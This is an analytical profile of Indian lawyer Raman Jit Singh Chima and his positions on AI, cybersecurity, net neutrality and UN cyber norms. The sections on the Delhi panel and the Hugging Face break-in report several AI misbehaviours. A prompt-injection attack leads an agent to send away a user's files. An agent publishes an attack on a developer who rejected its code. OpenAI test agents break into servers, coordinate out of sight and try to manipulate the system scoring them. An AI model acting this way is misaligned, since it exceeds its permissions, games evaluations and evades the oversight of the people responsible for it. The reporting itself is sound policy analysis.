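# Raman Jit Singh Chima on AI, human rights and cybersecurity policy

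## Career and the public record of his views

Raman Jit Singh Chima is an Indian lawyer who works on internet regulation, cybersecurity and the governance of artificial intelligence. He was Asia Pacific policy director and global cybersecurity lead at Access Now, an international non-profit that campaigns for human rights in digital technology. Before that he worked for Google in Delhi. He also helped start India's campaign for net neutrality and assisted the lawyers in the country's best-known Supreme Court case on online speech. He studied cybersecurity after his legal training and came to AI through internet regulation.

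### Law school, the courts and Google

Chima studied at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. There he co-founded the Indian Journal of Law and Technology and was later elected its chief editor, according to Access Now's *Raman Jit Singh Chima (Archived Bio)*. According to *Raman Jit Singh Chima*, an older, undated profile from Access Now's RightsCon conference, he clerked for Justice V.S. Sirpurkar of the Supreme Court of India and studied internet regulation as a research fellow with the Sarai programme at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies. The profile also lists his 2009 contribution to the first report on internet freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political liberties.

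From 2010 to 2014, Chima was policy counsel and government affairs manager at Google, a job that involves presenting the company's case to officials. He also held senior roles in industry associations. Within two years of leaving Google, he was opposing a very large lobbying effort by Facebook. Neither biography includes his own thoughts on the change, so it is unclear whether working at Google made him a critic of corporate lobbying.

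### Shreya Singhal v. Union of India

In March 2015 the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online, or false messages meant to annoy. Shreya Singhal, then a law student, had petitioned the court after police in Maharashtra arrested two young women over a Facebook post. The government defended the section partly by arguing that speech spreads faster and further online than in print. The judges accepted that the internet differs from print, but they found the offence so vague that it covered speech the Constitution protects.

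The judgment also limited when companies that host speech must remove it. Indian law shields such a company (an "intermediary") from liability for what its users post if it removes unlawful material once it knows of it. The court held that this duty arises only from a court order or a lawful notification by the government or its agency. A private complaint is not enough, so a company need not judge which of millions of complaints are valid.

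Both biographies credit Chima with assisting the legal team, without describing what he did. The nearest thing to his own account of why the case matters came eleven years later, in Access Now's *Submission on the proposed amendments to the Information Technology* (2026), which he signed with his colleagues Namrata Maheshwari and Faiz Naeem. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had proposed a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice, and had called the change "clarificatory and procedural in nature". Chima and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that advisories explain existing law and that making them binding would let the ministry create new duties without Parliament. They also argued that the rule would create a second way to have content removed, bypassing the safeguards in *Shreya Singhal*.

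They saw a similar risk in the deadlines for removing content, which earlier amendments had cut to as little as three hours. A company that faces liability and has three hours to decide will remove whatever it is unsure about. The user then has trouble challenging the removal, because a company's decisions are not open to constitutional review in the way a government's are. Access Now cited Germany, where a 24-hour limit for removing "manifestly unlawful" posts was widely criticized for encouraging excessive removal, and courts had to order some lawful content restored.

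The argument is weak in one respect, because *Shreya Singhal* itself already allows the government to require a removal by notification, without first going to court. The dispute is over the legal conditions on that power. The signatories have a good case on those conditions, since a duty to follow whatever guidance the ministry issues next is hard to know in advance and hard to contest.

Their example of a bad advisory was MeitY's March 2024 demand that companies obtain its approval before deploying AI systems it considered "unreliable" or "under-tested". MeitY withdrew the demand after widespread doubts about its legality. This largely explains why an internet lawyer speaks on AI in India. MeitY regulates online platforms and also leads AI policy, and it tried to control the release of AI systems through advisories, as it did with platforms. A lawyer who had spent a decade on the limits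 of such advisories could comment on their use for AI, regardless of how much he knew about the systems themselves.

### The net neutrality campaign

Net neutrality is the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike. Zero rating, in which an operator lets customers use selected services without paying for the data, departs from that principle. Days after the *Shreya Singhal* judgment, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India published a consultation paper in which it seemed to take zero rating for granted. According to Waging Nonviolence's *How India saved the Internet* (2016), the regulator asked when and how to introduce the practice, but not whether to allow it. Journalists, lawyers and programmers organised in response under the name SaveTheInternet.in.

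Facebook became their main opponent. Its Free Basics service gave users free access to more than 100 websites and applications, Fortune (2015) reported. Only 19 percent of Indians were online, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that some internet was better than none. Michael Buckley, a Facebook vice president, told Waging Nonviolence that people who try the free sites see what the internet is for, and some then decide to spend part of a small family budget on data. By this argument, zero rating helps people whom the market has left out get online, and a strict reading of net neutrality would keep them offline.

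The campaigners replied that Facebook approved the sites. Anything outside the selection would still cost money, which would give the chosen services an advantage over local competitors and leave the poorest users with a smaller internet than everyone else. Amba Kak, a lawyer who had written a master's thesis on zero rating, asked whether the free version would carry video and images, since people who could not read would get little from it without them. Which side was right depended largely on whether most users soon moved from Free Basics to full paid access, as Facebook's case required. In Waging Nonviolence's report of the debate, neither side offered figures on how many did.

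Both camps then tried to show the regulator that they had public support. Facebook bought newspaper, television and cinema advertising and prompted its users to send a ready-made message in support of "digital equality". It claimed that more than 16 million people had sent it. Most of the messages did not answer the consultation's questions, and the regulator accepted only 1.6 million. SaveTheInternet.in also supplied a template, but it opened in the sender's own email program and the organisers encouraged people to rewrite it. They also put the policy papers into plain language and persuaded a comedy group, All India Bakchod, to make explanatory videos. More than a million people responded through the site. The regulator's chairman, R.S. Sharma, told The Hindu that "consultation papers are not opinion polls".

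On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned discriminatory pricing for data, which ended zero rating in India. Columbia University called the decision a major defeat for Facebook and gave much of the credit to a new definition of net neutrality by Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist. In July 2018 the telecommunications department approved broader neutrality rules. The ban ended the legal dispute in India but did not establish how many people Free Basics would have brought online.

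Chima's role in the campaign is less clear. Access Now describes him as a co-founder, while RightsCon earlier called him a "founding volunteer". Waging Nonviolence names Nikhil Pahwa, Apar Gupta, Kak and Kiran Jonnalagadda among the organisers and does not mention him. The difference may mean little in a volunteer campaign that grew through a chat group. In August 2016 its members set up a permanent body, the Internet Freedom Foundation, which goes to court over censorship and surveillance. Chima was one of its eight founders, alongside Pahwa, Gupta and Jonnalagadda, so he probably belonged to the campaign's inner group. He also helped to found the Article 21 Trust, and Forbes put him on its 2016 list of Indian leaders under 30.

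The campaign fits the lesson that a company will present its product as a public good and that a regulator can be persuaded to look past the slogan, but the words are from Pahwa, Kak and their colleagues and don't show that Chima drew this lesson himself. The closest documents on his side are two that Access Now lists on his profile: a press release welcoming the ruling and a June 2016 post that describes both main models of zero rating as discrimination harmful to human rights. These establish his employer's position, whereas he signed a full argument on government power over speech.

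### Access Now and the rights-based approach

The earliest document on Access Now's profile of him dates from June 2015, so his work there probably overlapped with the net neutrality campaign. The organisation lobbies governments and companies, intervenes in court cases, gives grants to local groups and runs a 24-hour helpline for activists and journalists whose devices or accounts are under attack. It also coordinates #KeepItOn, a coalition against internet shutdowns. Alejandro Mayoral Baños and Arzu Geybulla have led Access Now together since January 2026, according to its *Strengthening the foundation*.

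Access Now wants AI regulation to be founded on human rights frameworks, with binding legal norms for both the state and private companies. This rights-based approach means judging a technology or a law by existing human rights duties. Any restriction of a right must rest on clear, public law (legality), be used only if no milder measure would do (necessity), and cause no harm out of scale with its aim (proportionality). The person affected must also be able to challenge the decision and have it put right (remedy).

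In the 2026 submission, Chima and the other signatories applied all four tests of legality, necessity, proportionality and remedy. They objected on grounds of legality to creating binding duties by executive rule. They found that the proposed wording on data retention could lead to longer storage without clear limits, contrary to necessity and proportionality, and they complained that secret blocking orders leave people without a remedy. Courts and ministries that already know these tests can use them at once, because they don't require a forecast of what AI will be able to do. But the tests provide no method for estimating how likely a future danger is, and they are hard to apply where harm comes from a failure that nobody ordered.

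In 2019 Chima took up a Chevening Cybersecurity Fellowship and studied at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Raman Jit Singh Chima*, he has been involved in two sets of United Nations talks. One concerned cyber norms, the voluntary, non-binding rules on how states should behave in cyberspace. Until 2025 states negotiated these in the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which all UN members could join. The other talks produced the UN Cybercrime Convention, a treaty under which states criminalise certain computer-related acts and share electronic evidence. The two have opposing implications for a human rights lawyer because the norms are meant to restrain governments, while the treaty gives them powers to investigate people.

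### His position in late 2026

On 20 February 2026 Chima spoke on a panel about AI and cybersecurity at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Access Now described him as its global cybersecurity lead. On 7 May he signed the submission to MeitY as senior international counsel and Asia Pacific policy director. Access Now currently labels his biography "Archived Bio". The label is undated, and the biography still refers to his posts in the present tense.

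Access Now uses the same label for at least one person who has left. *Brett Solomon (Archived Bio)* describes its former executive director, who stepped down in 2024, though that page gives his title as "Ex-Executive Director" and is written in the past tense. As weaker evidence, Access Now's *Faiz Naeem*, the profile of a colleague who signed in May, includes a statement on Bangladesh dated 26 November 2026 that is missing from Chima's profile. The label and dates are consistent with Chima leaving after 7 May 2026 but do not establish that he did, and his biography names no later post.

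### Three kinds of record

Chima's spoken statements are the best evidence of what he himself thinks because the words are his, but they are brief, and moderators' questions shape them. At the Delhi summit he spoke under an Access Now title on a panel that Access Now had helped to organise, so even there a listener could not be sure which opinions were his own and which were his employer's. A remark that goes beyond anything the organisation has published is therefore better evidence of his own views than one that repeats its policy.

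Written submissions contain longer and more careful arguments, but they are usually joint work. Chima can fairly be held to the positions in submissions he signed, though he may not have drafted any particular sentence or chosen the same emphasis alone. A listing on his profile is weaker evidence of his views when the text does not name him. The May 2026 submission appears on both his profile and Naeem's, as does Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026), a press release that quotes two other staff members but neither Chima nor Naeem. Such documents show what Access Now wanted while he directed its policy in the region. He probably agrees with most of it, but that is an inference from his senior role and should carry less weight than a quotation.

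Counts of internet shutdowns and forensic examinations of infected phones can test the factual claims on which Chima's arguments depend, such as the claim that governments routinely turn to shutdowns. This evidence contains no opinions, but it still needs checking because Access Now gathers some of it and also campaigns on the results.

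## Spoken statements on AI risk and UN cyber norms

Chima gave his views on AI risk during a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Access Now and Global Partners Digital, both civil society organisations, organised the panel, and Nirmal John of The Economic Times moderated it. The other speakers were Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador; Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal; Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital; and Nikolas Schmidt of the OECD, an organisation of 38 governments that advises on economic policy.

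Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) contains the transcript and an automatic summary that credits Chima with two points made by others. Engtoft raised the idea that only a "Chernobyl" would lead to AI regulation. When John asked Chima about it, he said he hoped nobody needed a nuclear meltdown before acting. Lea Kaspar, who runs Global Partners Digital, argued in her closing remarks that privacy and security support each other. Chima probably agrees with both points.

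### The CIA triad

The panel took its structure from the CIA triad, the three standard aims of information security: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can alter it without permission) and availability (people can use it when they need it). Alejandro Mayoral Baños of Access Now opened by linking each aim to human rights. A breach of confidentiality threatens privacy, a failure of integrity distorts facts and public debate, and a loss of availability cuts people off from essential services.

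The match is looser for integrity than for the other two. A false news story that reaches readers exactly as written has integrity in the technical sense. Treating disinformation as a security failure also carries a risk for human rights groups, because governments can then use security law against speech. Canales recalled that civil society had resisted attempts to do this during the UN Cybercrime Convention negotiations.

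Tiwari explained that OpenClaw, an AI agent that had become popular very quickly, can use its owner's whole file system and online accounts. Such an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, for instance as white text on a white background. The language model cannot distinguish this instruction from the owner's request, so the hidden text might make the agent send away every file in a folder. Tiwari called this by far the biggest threat to end-to-end encryption that Signal had seen. Encrypting a message in transit does little to protect it if an agent on either phone can read the screen and pass on what it finds.

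### Everyday insecurity and existential risk

Chima began his argument by saying that too much of the debate on AI security had come from "very particular existential risk concerns", meaning fears that AI could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. He called these concerns "still valid", but linked them to Skynet, the rogue AI that seizes nuclear weapons in the *Terminator* films, and said this was not the concern people face every day.

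He did not finish his next sentence, but he seemed to mean that careless use of AI could undo some 15 years of work on making the internet and ordinary devices more secure. He gave the AI agent OpenClaw as an example. He noted that people were behind some of what the agent seemed to do by itself, but he still found its security holes alarming. This implies that a system can be dangerous without being very autonomous.

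He then predicted that attention would go first to businesses and to the powerful people whom journalists speak to. Governments would meanwhile build AI into welfare and other public services, and the people who depend on those services would have their problems fixed last.

Chima gave no evidence for this order, but Tiwari's remedy unintentionally supports it. Tiwari doubted that regulation would prevent most of the risks, because industry captures the standards and carries on as before. He said "you can't regulate your way into making organizations practice good cybersecurity". He put more trust in paying customers. If a bank suffers a breach through an AI feature in Windows, he argued, its executives can call Microsoft's chief executive to demand an explanation, and enough such calls will change the product. As evidence, he cited Microsoft Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds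 and stores it on the computer. He said Microsoft delayed Recall by a year and improved its security after public pressure.

A welfare claimant cannot make that telephone call. Claimants benefit when the bank's complaint leads to a repair in software that everybody uses, and Tiwari's main proposal would make such a repair by having operating systems require an AI agent to ask permission before it reads sensitive material, as a phone app must before it opens the photo library. But when a benefits office makes a bad automated decision, there is no large customer to complain. Schmidt said he was not sure he agreed with Tiwari about regulation, and his doubt is most justified for public services.

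Chima concluded tentatively, "maybe should we go slower?" He did not propose a pause, a law or a test for systems to pass. Later he quoted his laptop sticker from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, "move deliberately and maintain things", a reply to Silicon Valley's old advice to move fast and break things. He added that acceleration often has "very particular business motives behind it", which may be bad for vulnerable communities, public health, the internet and even the technology itself.

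### The Delhi summit and its critics

The remark about business motives suited the occasion better than the one about Skynet. India's summit focused on what AI could deliver, and Engtoft had heard someone say "accelerate baby accelerate" that day. Nadkarni (2026) reviewed the event favourably in *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, citing participants from more than 100 countries, a multilateral declaration and initiatives on trusted AI and workforce skills.

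Access Now was more guarded. The evening before the panel, it hosted a discussion outside the formal agenda with the research groups AI Now and Aapti Institute. In its invitation, Access Now said the discussion would cover where AI was heading and "what is being left unsaid in official rooms". The speakers included Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act. Chima's suspicion of commercial haste was similar in spirit, but he voiced it on the official programme and did not judge the summit as a whole. Canales was kinder to India, the summit's host. She thought it was partly looking for another way to innovate, and welcomed that.

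Going slower also has a drawback that Chima did not discuss. A government that has so far had little use of AI may see delay as protecting the countries already ahead, and that objection mattered for the Delhi audience. Engtoft, who also wanted to pause the hype, told the panel that 34 countries hold all of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that access to the technology had been one of the summit's most important themes.

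### What the Bletchley summit discussed

To illustrate the imbalance, Chima cited the first AI summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He said that, on AI and security, the summit had focused on whether AI could undermine the protection or operation of critical nuclear facilities.

The official record does not support his statement. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but did not mention nuclear facilities. The UK government's notes on the first day's eight roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention them either. The session on misuse covered cyberattacks and the design of biological and chemical weapons. Other sessions covered loss of human control over AI, and harm to democracy, human rights and equality. *UK AI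 Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singled out biosecurity as a common focus of international governance at the time.

Chima's view of priorities was better supported. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants found the dangers of misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability in the most advanced models "particularly pressing". But they also wanted governments to tackle existing harms with the same energy, and the roundtable on developers' duties treated stronger cybersecurity as a foundation for everything else.

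He may have been thinking of conversations outside the sessions. Even so, the slip helps his argument, because the Skynet comparison makes the safety agenda look more fanciful than it was. Much of that agenda was about people using AI to break into computers, and cybersecurity is his own field.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Five months after the panel, a security breach tested his contrast between everyday insecurity and rogue AI. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run its own code, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and changed its alarms so that serious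 ones reach a person within minutes.

These weaknesses are well known and so are their fixes, which supports Chima's emphasis on ordinary security. The attacker fits his argument less well, because it was a group of OpenAI's own agents taking an internal test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Ajeya Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that after finding the test answers, the agents turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating.

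In 2023, the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control found it reassuring that AI systems needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. That reassurance was gone by July 2026, when a loss of control had become an everyday security incident, with a named victim and a police report. The two concerns that Chima set against each other in Delhi can therefore no longer be treated as alternatives.

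Cotra's reading of the case conflicts even more with Chima's view. She called relying only on securing companies' test environments a "losing battle", because in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look for new holes. She wants research into how to stop models from wanting to cheat, and minimum standards enforced on every company alike. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she described the attack as a major warning shot and possibly the last. If Cotra is right, patching like Hugging Face's helps only temporarily, and lasting everyday security depends on the research into advanced AI that Chima thinks gets too much attention.

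The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about the break-in. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. They concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. These limitations don't make the contrast with Skynet valid, since the agents' behaviour is alarming whatever their motives.

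The affair makes Chima's prediction about who gets protected last more plausible. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident, but few welfare offices or small charities could do this.

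He and the people most worried about losing control of AI agree more about the pace of development than his remarks suggest. The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control raised the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, some development of the most advanced AI.

### AI incident reporting

Chima's most practical proposal in Delhi was that the UN or Switzerland should follow up on AI incident reporting, the recording of harms and failures caused by AI systems so that others can learn from them. He said people had been asking for a register since the first AI summit. But bringing together those who report AI incidents and those who report cybersecurity incidents, he said, requires first translating between them and then having to "bridge the looks of horror" when they realise that their systems do not connect.

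One of Tiwari's stories shows why the systems differ. OpenClaw had offered a change to an open-source program, and the developer in charge rejected it. The agent then set up a blog, published an attack on the developer and promoted it around the internet. There was no break-in or data leak, so a cybersecurity team might have nothing to record, but an AI incident register would be meant for such a case. A stolen password would ordinarily be recorded by the cybersecurity team and not in the AI register. *AI Incident Reporting*, from CeRAI, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also treats the two separately. It reviews AI incident databases and then IT incident frameworks, with the limitations of each, before proposing a framework for India.

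The Hugging Face break-in belonged in both kinds of register. Hugging Face disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A common system might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's models sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported the warning signs it had seen since May. Because joining the registers would not reveal incidents that nobody reports, a duty to report may matter more than the connection Chima asked for.

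Schmidt replied that the OECD had already developed a framework for reporting AI incidents and wanted governments and companies to apply it widely. He added that cybersecurity incidents could be discussed in the same way, which seems to concede Chima's point. He also defended the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, through which leading developers publish how they identify and reduce risks, including by attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. He argued that companies have an interest in taking part because customers want systems they can trust. Outsiders can use these reports to hold a company to its stated precautions, but the reports don't cover its accidents, which Chima wants on record.

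### Norms, the public core and the "digital Geneva Convention"

John then asked what AI diplomats should learn from the long UN talks on cybersecurity. Chima traced those talks to rivalry between great powers. Russia had pressed for the UN to act, and governments then argued over whether they needed a binding treaty. They agreed on voluntary, non-binding cyber norms. Chima admitted that "voluntary, non-binding" makes the norms sound useless but insisted that they are not. He said that in diplomats' language they mean that the UN Charter and international law apply to state cyber operations, which states otherwise like to treat as a matter of sovereignty and national security.

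Here Chima conflated the voluntary UN norms with international law, which already binds states. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) lists the eleven norms and the applicability of international law as separate results of the UN process. The distinction helps his case, because an attack that breaches a voluntary norm may also violate international law.

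The norms' effect on what states do is less certain. Engtoft said that after more than a decade of negotiation the number of attacks still rises every year, while governments get worse at catching those responsible. Kaspar said that agreed expectations had made states more predictable, though they had not removed the risk. Some participants would prefer binding rules. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a speaker from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations argued that a universal treaty would have more lasting results than voluntary norms.

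Chima also wanted AI diplomats to learn from how technical experts had pushed governments further than they would have gone alone. His example was the idea that states should leave the "public core" of the internet alone in their cyber operations, even during conflict. The public core is the shared infrastructure on which everyone depends, such as the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Chima called the idea a potential extension of the agreed norms. He did not suggest an equivalent for AI.

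Chima warned newcomers about language. He said a company, which he did not name, had pushed very hard for a "digital Geneva Convention" (Microsoft began promoting one under that name in 2017). The idea horrified government lawyers, he said, because the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war, already apply to digital attacks. Asking for a new convention implies that they do not, and that whatever states and others now do online is acceptable.

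The danger is real in a negotiation, where a government accused of an attack would gladly reply that the rules don't exist yet. But states can avoid this implication by stating in a new treaty that it adds to existing law and doesn't replace any of it. The Geneva Conventions also apply mainly to armed conflict, and a treaty could help with the many cyberattacks that happen in peacetime, when states disagree more about what the law requires. Chima's argument is therefore strong against a careless slogan but weaker against treaties in general. He needs that distinction for AI, because Access Now itself wants binding rules for governments and companies.

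### The Open-Ended Working Group and its successor

A year before the Delhi panel, Access Now had taken a similar position at the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on cyber norms. Laura O'Brien delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement at 10th Session of OEWG on ICTs* (2025). Chima helped represent the policy as one of three contacts for the statement, but the words are not his.

O'Brien asked states to recognise the market in commercial spyware as a key threat, and called strong encryption one of the few affordable protections for its targets. She wanted governments to act against the trade under the existing norm on securing supply chains and preventing the spread of malicious tools. She welcomed a Red Cross conference resolution and legal brief as a clear statement that international law, including the law of war, applies in cyberspace. She opposed using the Cybercrime Convention negotiations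 as the model for a new treaty on state behaviour, though she accepted that they had given outside groups better access than the OEWG did. Her points on existing law and new treaties match what Chima said in Delhi, where he did not mention spyware.

The OEWG ended in July 2025 after states agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the UN Global Mechanism. In Access Now's *2025 Statement on cybersecurity, peace, and human security*, Peter Micek welcomed the change but asked for accountability and a proper role for civil society, arguing that temporary working groups had proved too slow for the threat. The new body held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. Its two thematic groups, one on security challenges and one on helping states build their capacities, meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

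States have already blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. The rules let a single government block an applicant without giving a reason, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to Tech Policy Press' *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. These exclusions undercut the lesson Chima drew from the public core, which depended on experts being able to tell diplomats what was going wrong.

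Cybersecurity and AI are more likely to be connected under the Global Mechanism than under the OEWG, which had no mandate to address AI. The Mechanism's first chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EU Cyber Direct sees this as an opportunity but expects the two processes to run in parallel unless somebody deliberately joins their agendas.

Chima addressed the new body on 22 July 2026 as Global Programme Director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, so he had a post outside Access Now by then. CADE's *APC urges UN Global Mechanism to prioritise human rights and inclusive cybersecurity* (2026) reports that he asked for more attention to human rights, civil society participation and vulnerable communities. O'Brien spoke for Access Now the same day and, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global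 Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), also called for action on the security risks of AI. Concern for vulnerable communities is common among digital rights groups, but Chima has now voiced it for two employers, which makes it somewhat more likely that the emphasis in Delhi was his own.

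## Written submissions on AI, biometrics and cybercrime law

The submissions Chima signed at Access Now are more specific than his remarks in Delhi. Between January 2025 and May 2026 he signed three that deal with AI, one to Sri Lanka and two to MeitY. His name comes last on each, so his colleagues may have done most of the drafting.

### Seven comments on India's AI report

On 7 January 2025 MeitY invited comments on a report by a subcommittee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. According to a brief by the business group USISPF (2025), the subcommittee preferred to apply existing laws rather than write new ones, because regulation carries costs. It proposed eight principles, coordination across ministries, and a database where AI incidents could be reported without penalty. Companies would make voluntary commitments. According to the legal information site Mondaq,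 these include model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits) and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

In Access Now's *Feedback on the "AI Governance Guidelines Development Report"* (2025), Chima, Shruti Narayan and Namrata Maheshwari strongly supported the report's principles and made seven comments. The most demanding called for disclosure commitments, such as transparency reports, to be mandatory "for government actors as well". The wording leaves unclear whether companies should also be bound, but the reason they gave was to keep the public sector accountable. That is a good reason, because customers can leave a company that hides the flaws in its AI, but people who claim benefits cannot choose a different government to assess them.

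The signatories also objected to traceability, which the subcommittee had mentioned as a way to deal with deepfakes. Each user would have a unique identifier so that investigators could follow a file back through a chain of messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. To trace files, an encrypted service would need to record who sent what, and its users rely on it because it can't do that. The signatories asked MeitY to exempt encrypted services and suggested better tools for reporting abuse and provenance records that let users check whether a file is genuine.

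These alternatives do less than traceability would, because a victim could report a deepfake and still never learn who made it. The signatories did not discuss this limitation. Their position is still defensible, because tracing would weaken everyone's privacy, while a determined forger could evade it by posting from a throwaway account.

The other comments were milder. Access Now wanted more diverse training data, environmental impact assessments, and channels for users and researchers to report errors. It also wanted academics and civil society consulted alongside industry, and an incident database open to public scrutiny. It did not ask for a separate AI law or a ban on any use of AI, and did not mention facial recognition.

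Other submissions took stronger positions on both sides. The Indian group IT for Change, in its *Submission to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Sub-Committee Report*, suggested borrowing from the EU's AI Act, which requires deployers of deepfake systems to disclose that the content is artificial. The Internet Governance Project (2025) replied to the ministry that machine learning had been in use for 30 years and that many worries about AI were not specific to it.

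### What the final guidelines took up

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions. A new drafting committee, also chaired by Ravindran, reviewed them and wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. With so many submissions, a match between one of Access Now's requests and the final text doesn't show that Access Now brought it about.

| Access Now's request | The November 2025 guidelines |
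|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure by public bodies | Transparency reports recommended for anyone developing or deploying AI; no separate duty on the state |
| No traceability on encrypted services | No exemption, though the committee noted the risk to privacy and called for further study |
| Civil society advice to the coordinating body | Suggested members are ministries, regulators and state advisory bodies, with a separate panel of experts |
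| Ways for users and researchers to report faults | Complaint systems in several languages that feed into product improvements; no dedicated channel for researchers |
| An incident database open to scrutiny | Individuals and organisations can report without penalty; no promise of public access |
| Environmental impact assessments | A general preference for smaller, resource-efficient models |

The government adopted much of the language but declined the main new duty. In December 2025 the minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Someone wronged by a government AI system therefore has only the remedies available under existing law.

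The incident database came closest to what Chima wanted. The committee proposed using the reporting system of CERT-In, India's cybersecurity response team, to monitor weaknesses in AI systems. In principle, this would join AI and cybersecurity reporting, which Chima was still asking for in Delhi three months later. But the committee also wanted the database to hold classified intelligence and promised confidentiality to organisations that report on themselves. Companies will probably report more if their names stay secret, and publishing anonymised summaries would still meet much of Access Now's demand for openness.

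### The case for voluntary measures

The drafting committee argued that existing laws cover many of the dangers. Police can already act against deepfake impersonation under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act governs training on personal data without consent. The committee preferred that bodies such as the Reserve Bank regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and it feared that heavy rules on a young industry would slow the spread of AI in farming, health and education. It also argued that voluntary measures are quicker to change, and that experience with them can show which ones to make compulsory later.

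Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, welcomed the approach to legal reform, telling Lokmat Times that it matched Nasscom's own recommendation to rely on existing statutes and fix real gaps before considering a general AI law. A parliamentary committee, however, had recommended exploring comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

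Waiting for evidence makes sense for commercial products whose harms are still poorly understood, but less so for the state. The committee expected voluntary measures to work through reputation, peer pressure, official certificates and venture capital, but police forces don't depend on venture capital. Existing law also offered less protection than it appeared to, because the data protection law was not yet in force when the committee completed its text. Still, Access Now had not asked for an AI law either. Judging by its comments, its main disagreement with MeitY was over whether public bodies must disclose the AI they use.

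### A harder line in Sri Lanka

The same three people had signed Access Now's *Submission on Sri Lanka's draft National Strategy on AI* (2025) on 6 January, the day before India published its report. Here they asked for much more. According to Digital Watch's *Sri Lanka's National Strategy on AI*, the government wanted to adopt AI rapidly, starting with "quick-win projects" in healthcare, education and public services. The signatories replied that mistakes do the most damage in these areas, and that fear of losing a global race was no reason to hurry. Thirteen months later, in Delhi, Chima again suggested going slower.

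Their main example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities used an algorithm that treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of possible fraud. They wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to repay benefits. The government resigned over it in 2021. In Delhi, Chima could have cited the case to support his prediction about who gets protected last.

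The signatories wanted Sri Lanka's parliament to make every public body disclose the AI systems it was developing or using. A public register, like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam, would list each system's purpose, whom it affects, what data it uses, who built it and whom to contact about an error. They also wanted a right to an explanation. Sri Lankan law lets people request a review only of decisions that are made entirely by machine and have an "irreversible and continuous" effect. An agency can avoid a review by having an official approve whatever the software recommends, so the signatories wanted the law to cover decisions in which a human plays only a small part.

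They proposed banning any use of AI that causes irreversible harm to human rights, where nothing can reduce the harm and no adequate remedy exists. Their list included autonomous weapons, indiscriminate biometric surveillance (identifying or tracking people by bodily features such as the face), and the use of AI alone to decide who may receive essential services. The test is sensible, but the list goes beyond it. It covers any use of AI at a border to decide who may enter, which would seem to include an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. If the gate fails, an officer can check the passport, so the harm can be reversed and remedied.

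In both India and Sri Lanka, the signatories wanted compulsory disclosure by the state, consultation beyond industry, ways for the public to report problems, and protection for personal data used in training. They asked for bans and new legislation only in Sri Lanka. They gave no reason for this in either document, but they may have thought that a country still choosing its strategy would be more open to such demands, or that India would reject them. Sri Lanka's government has since planned a roadmap for AI legislation, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months*.

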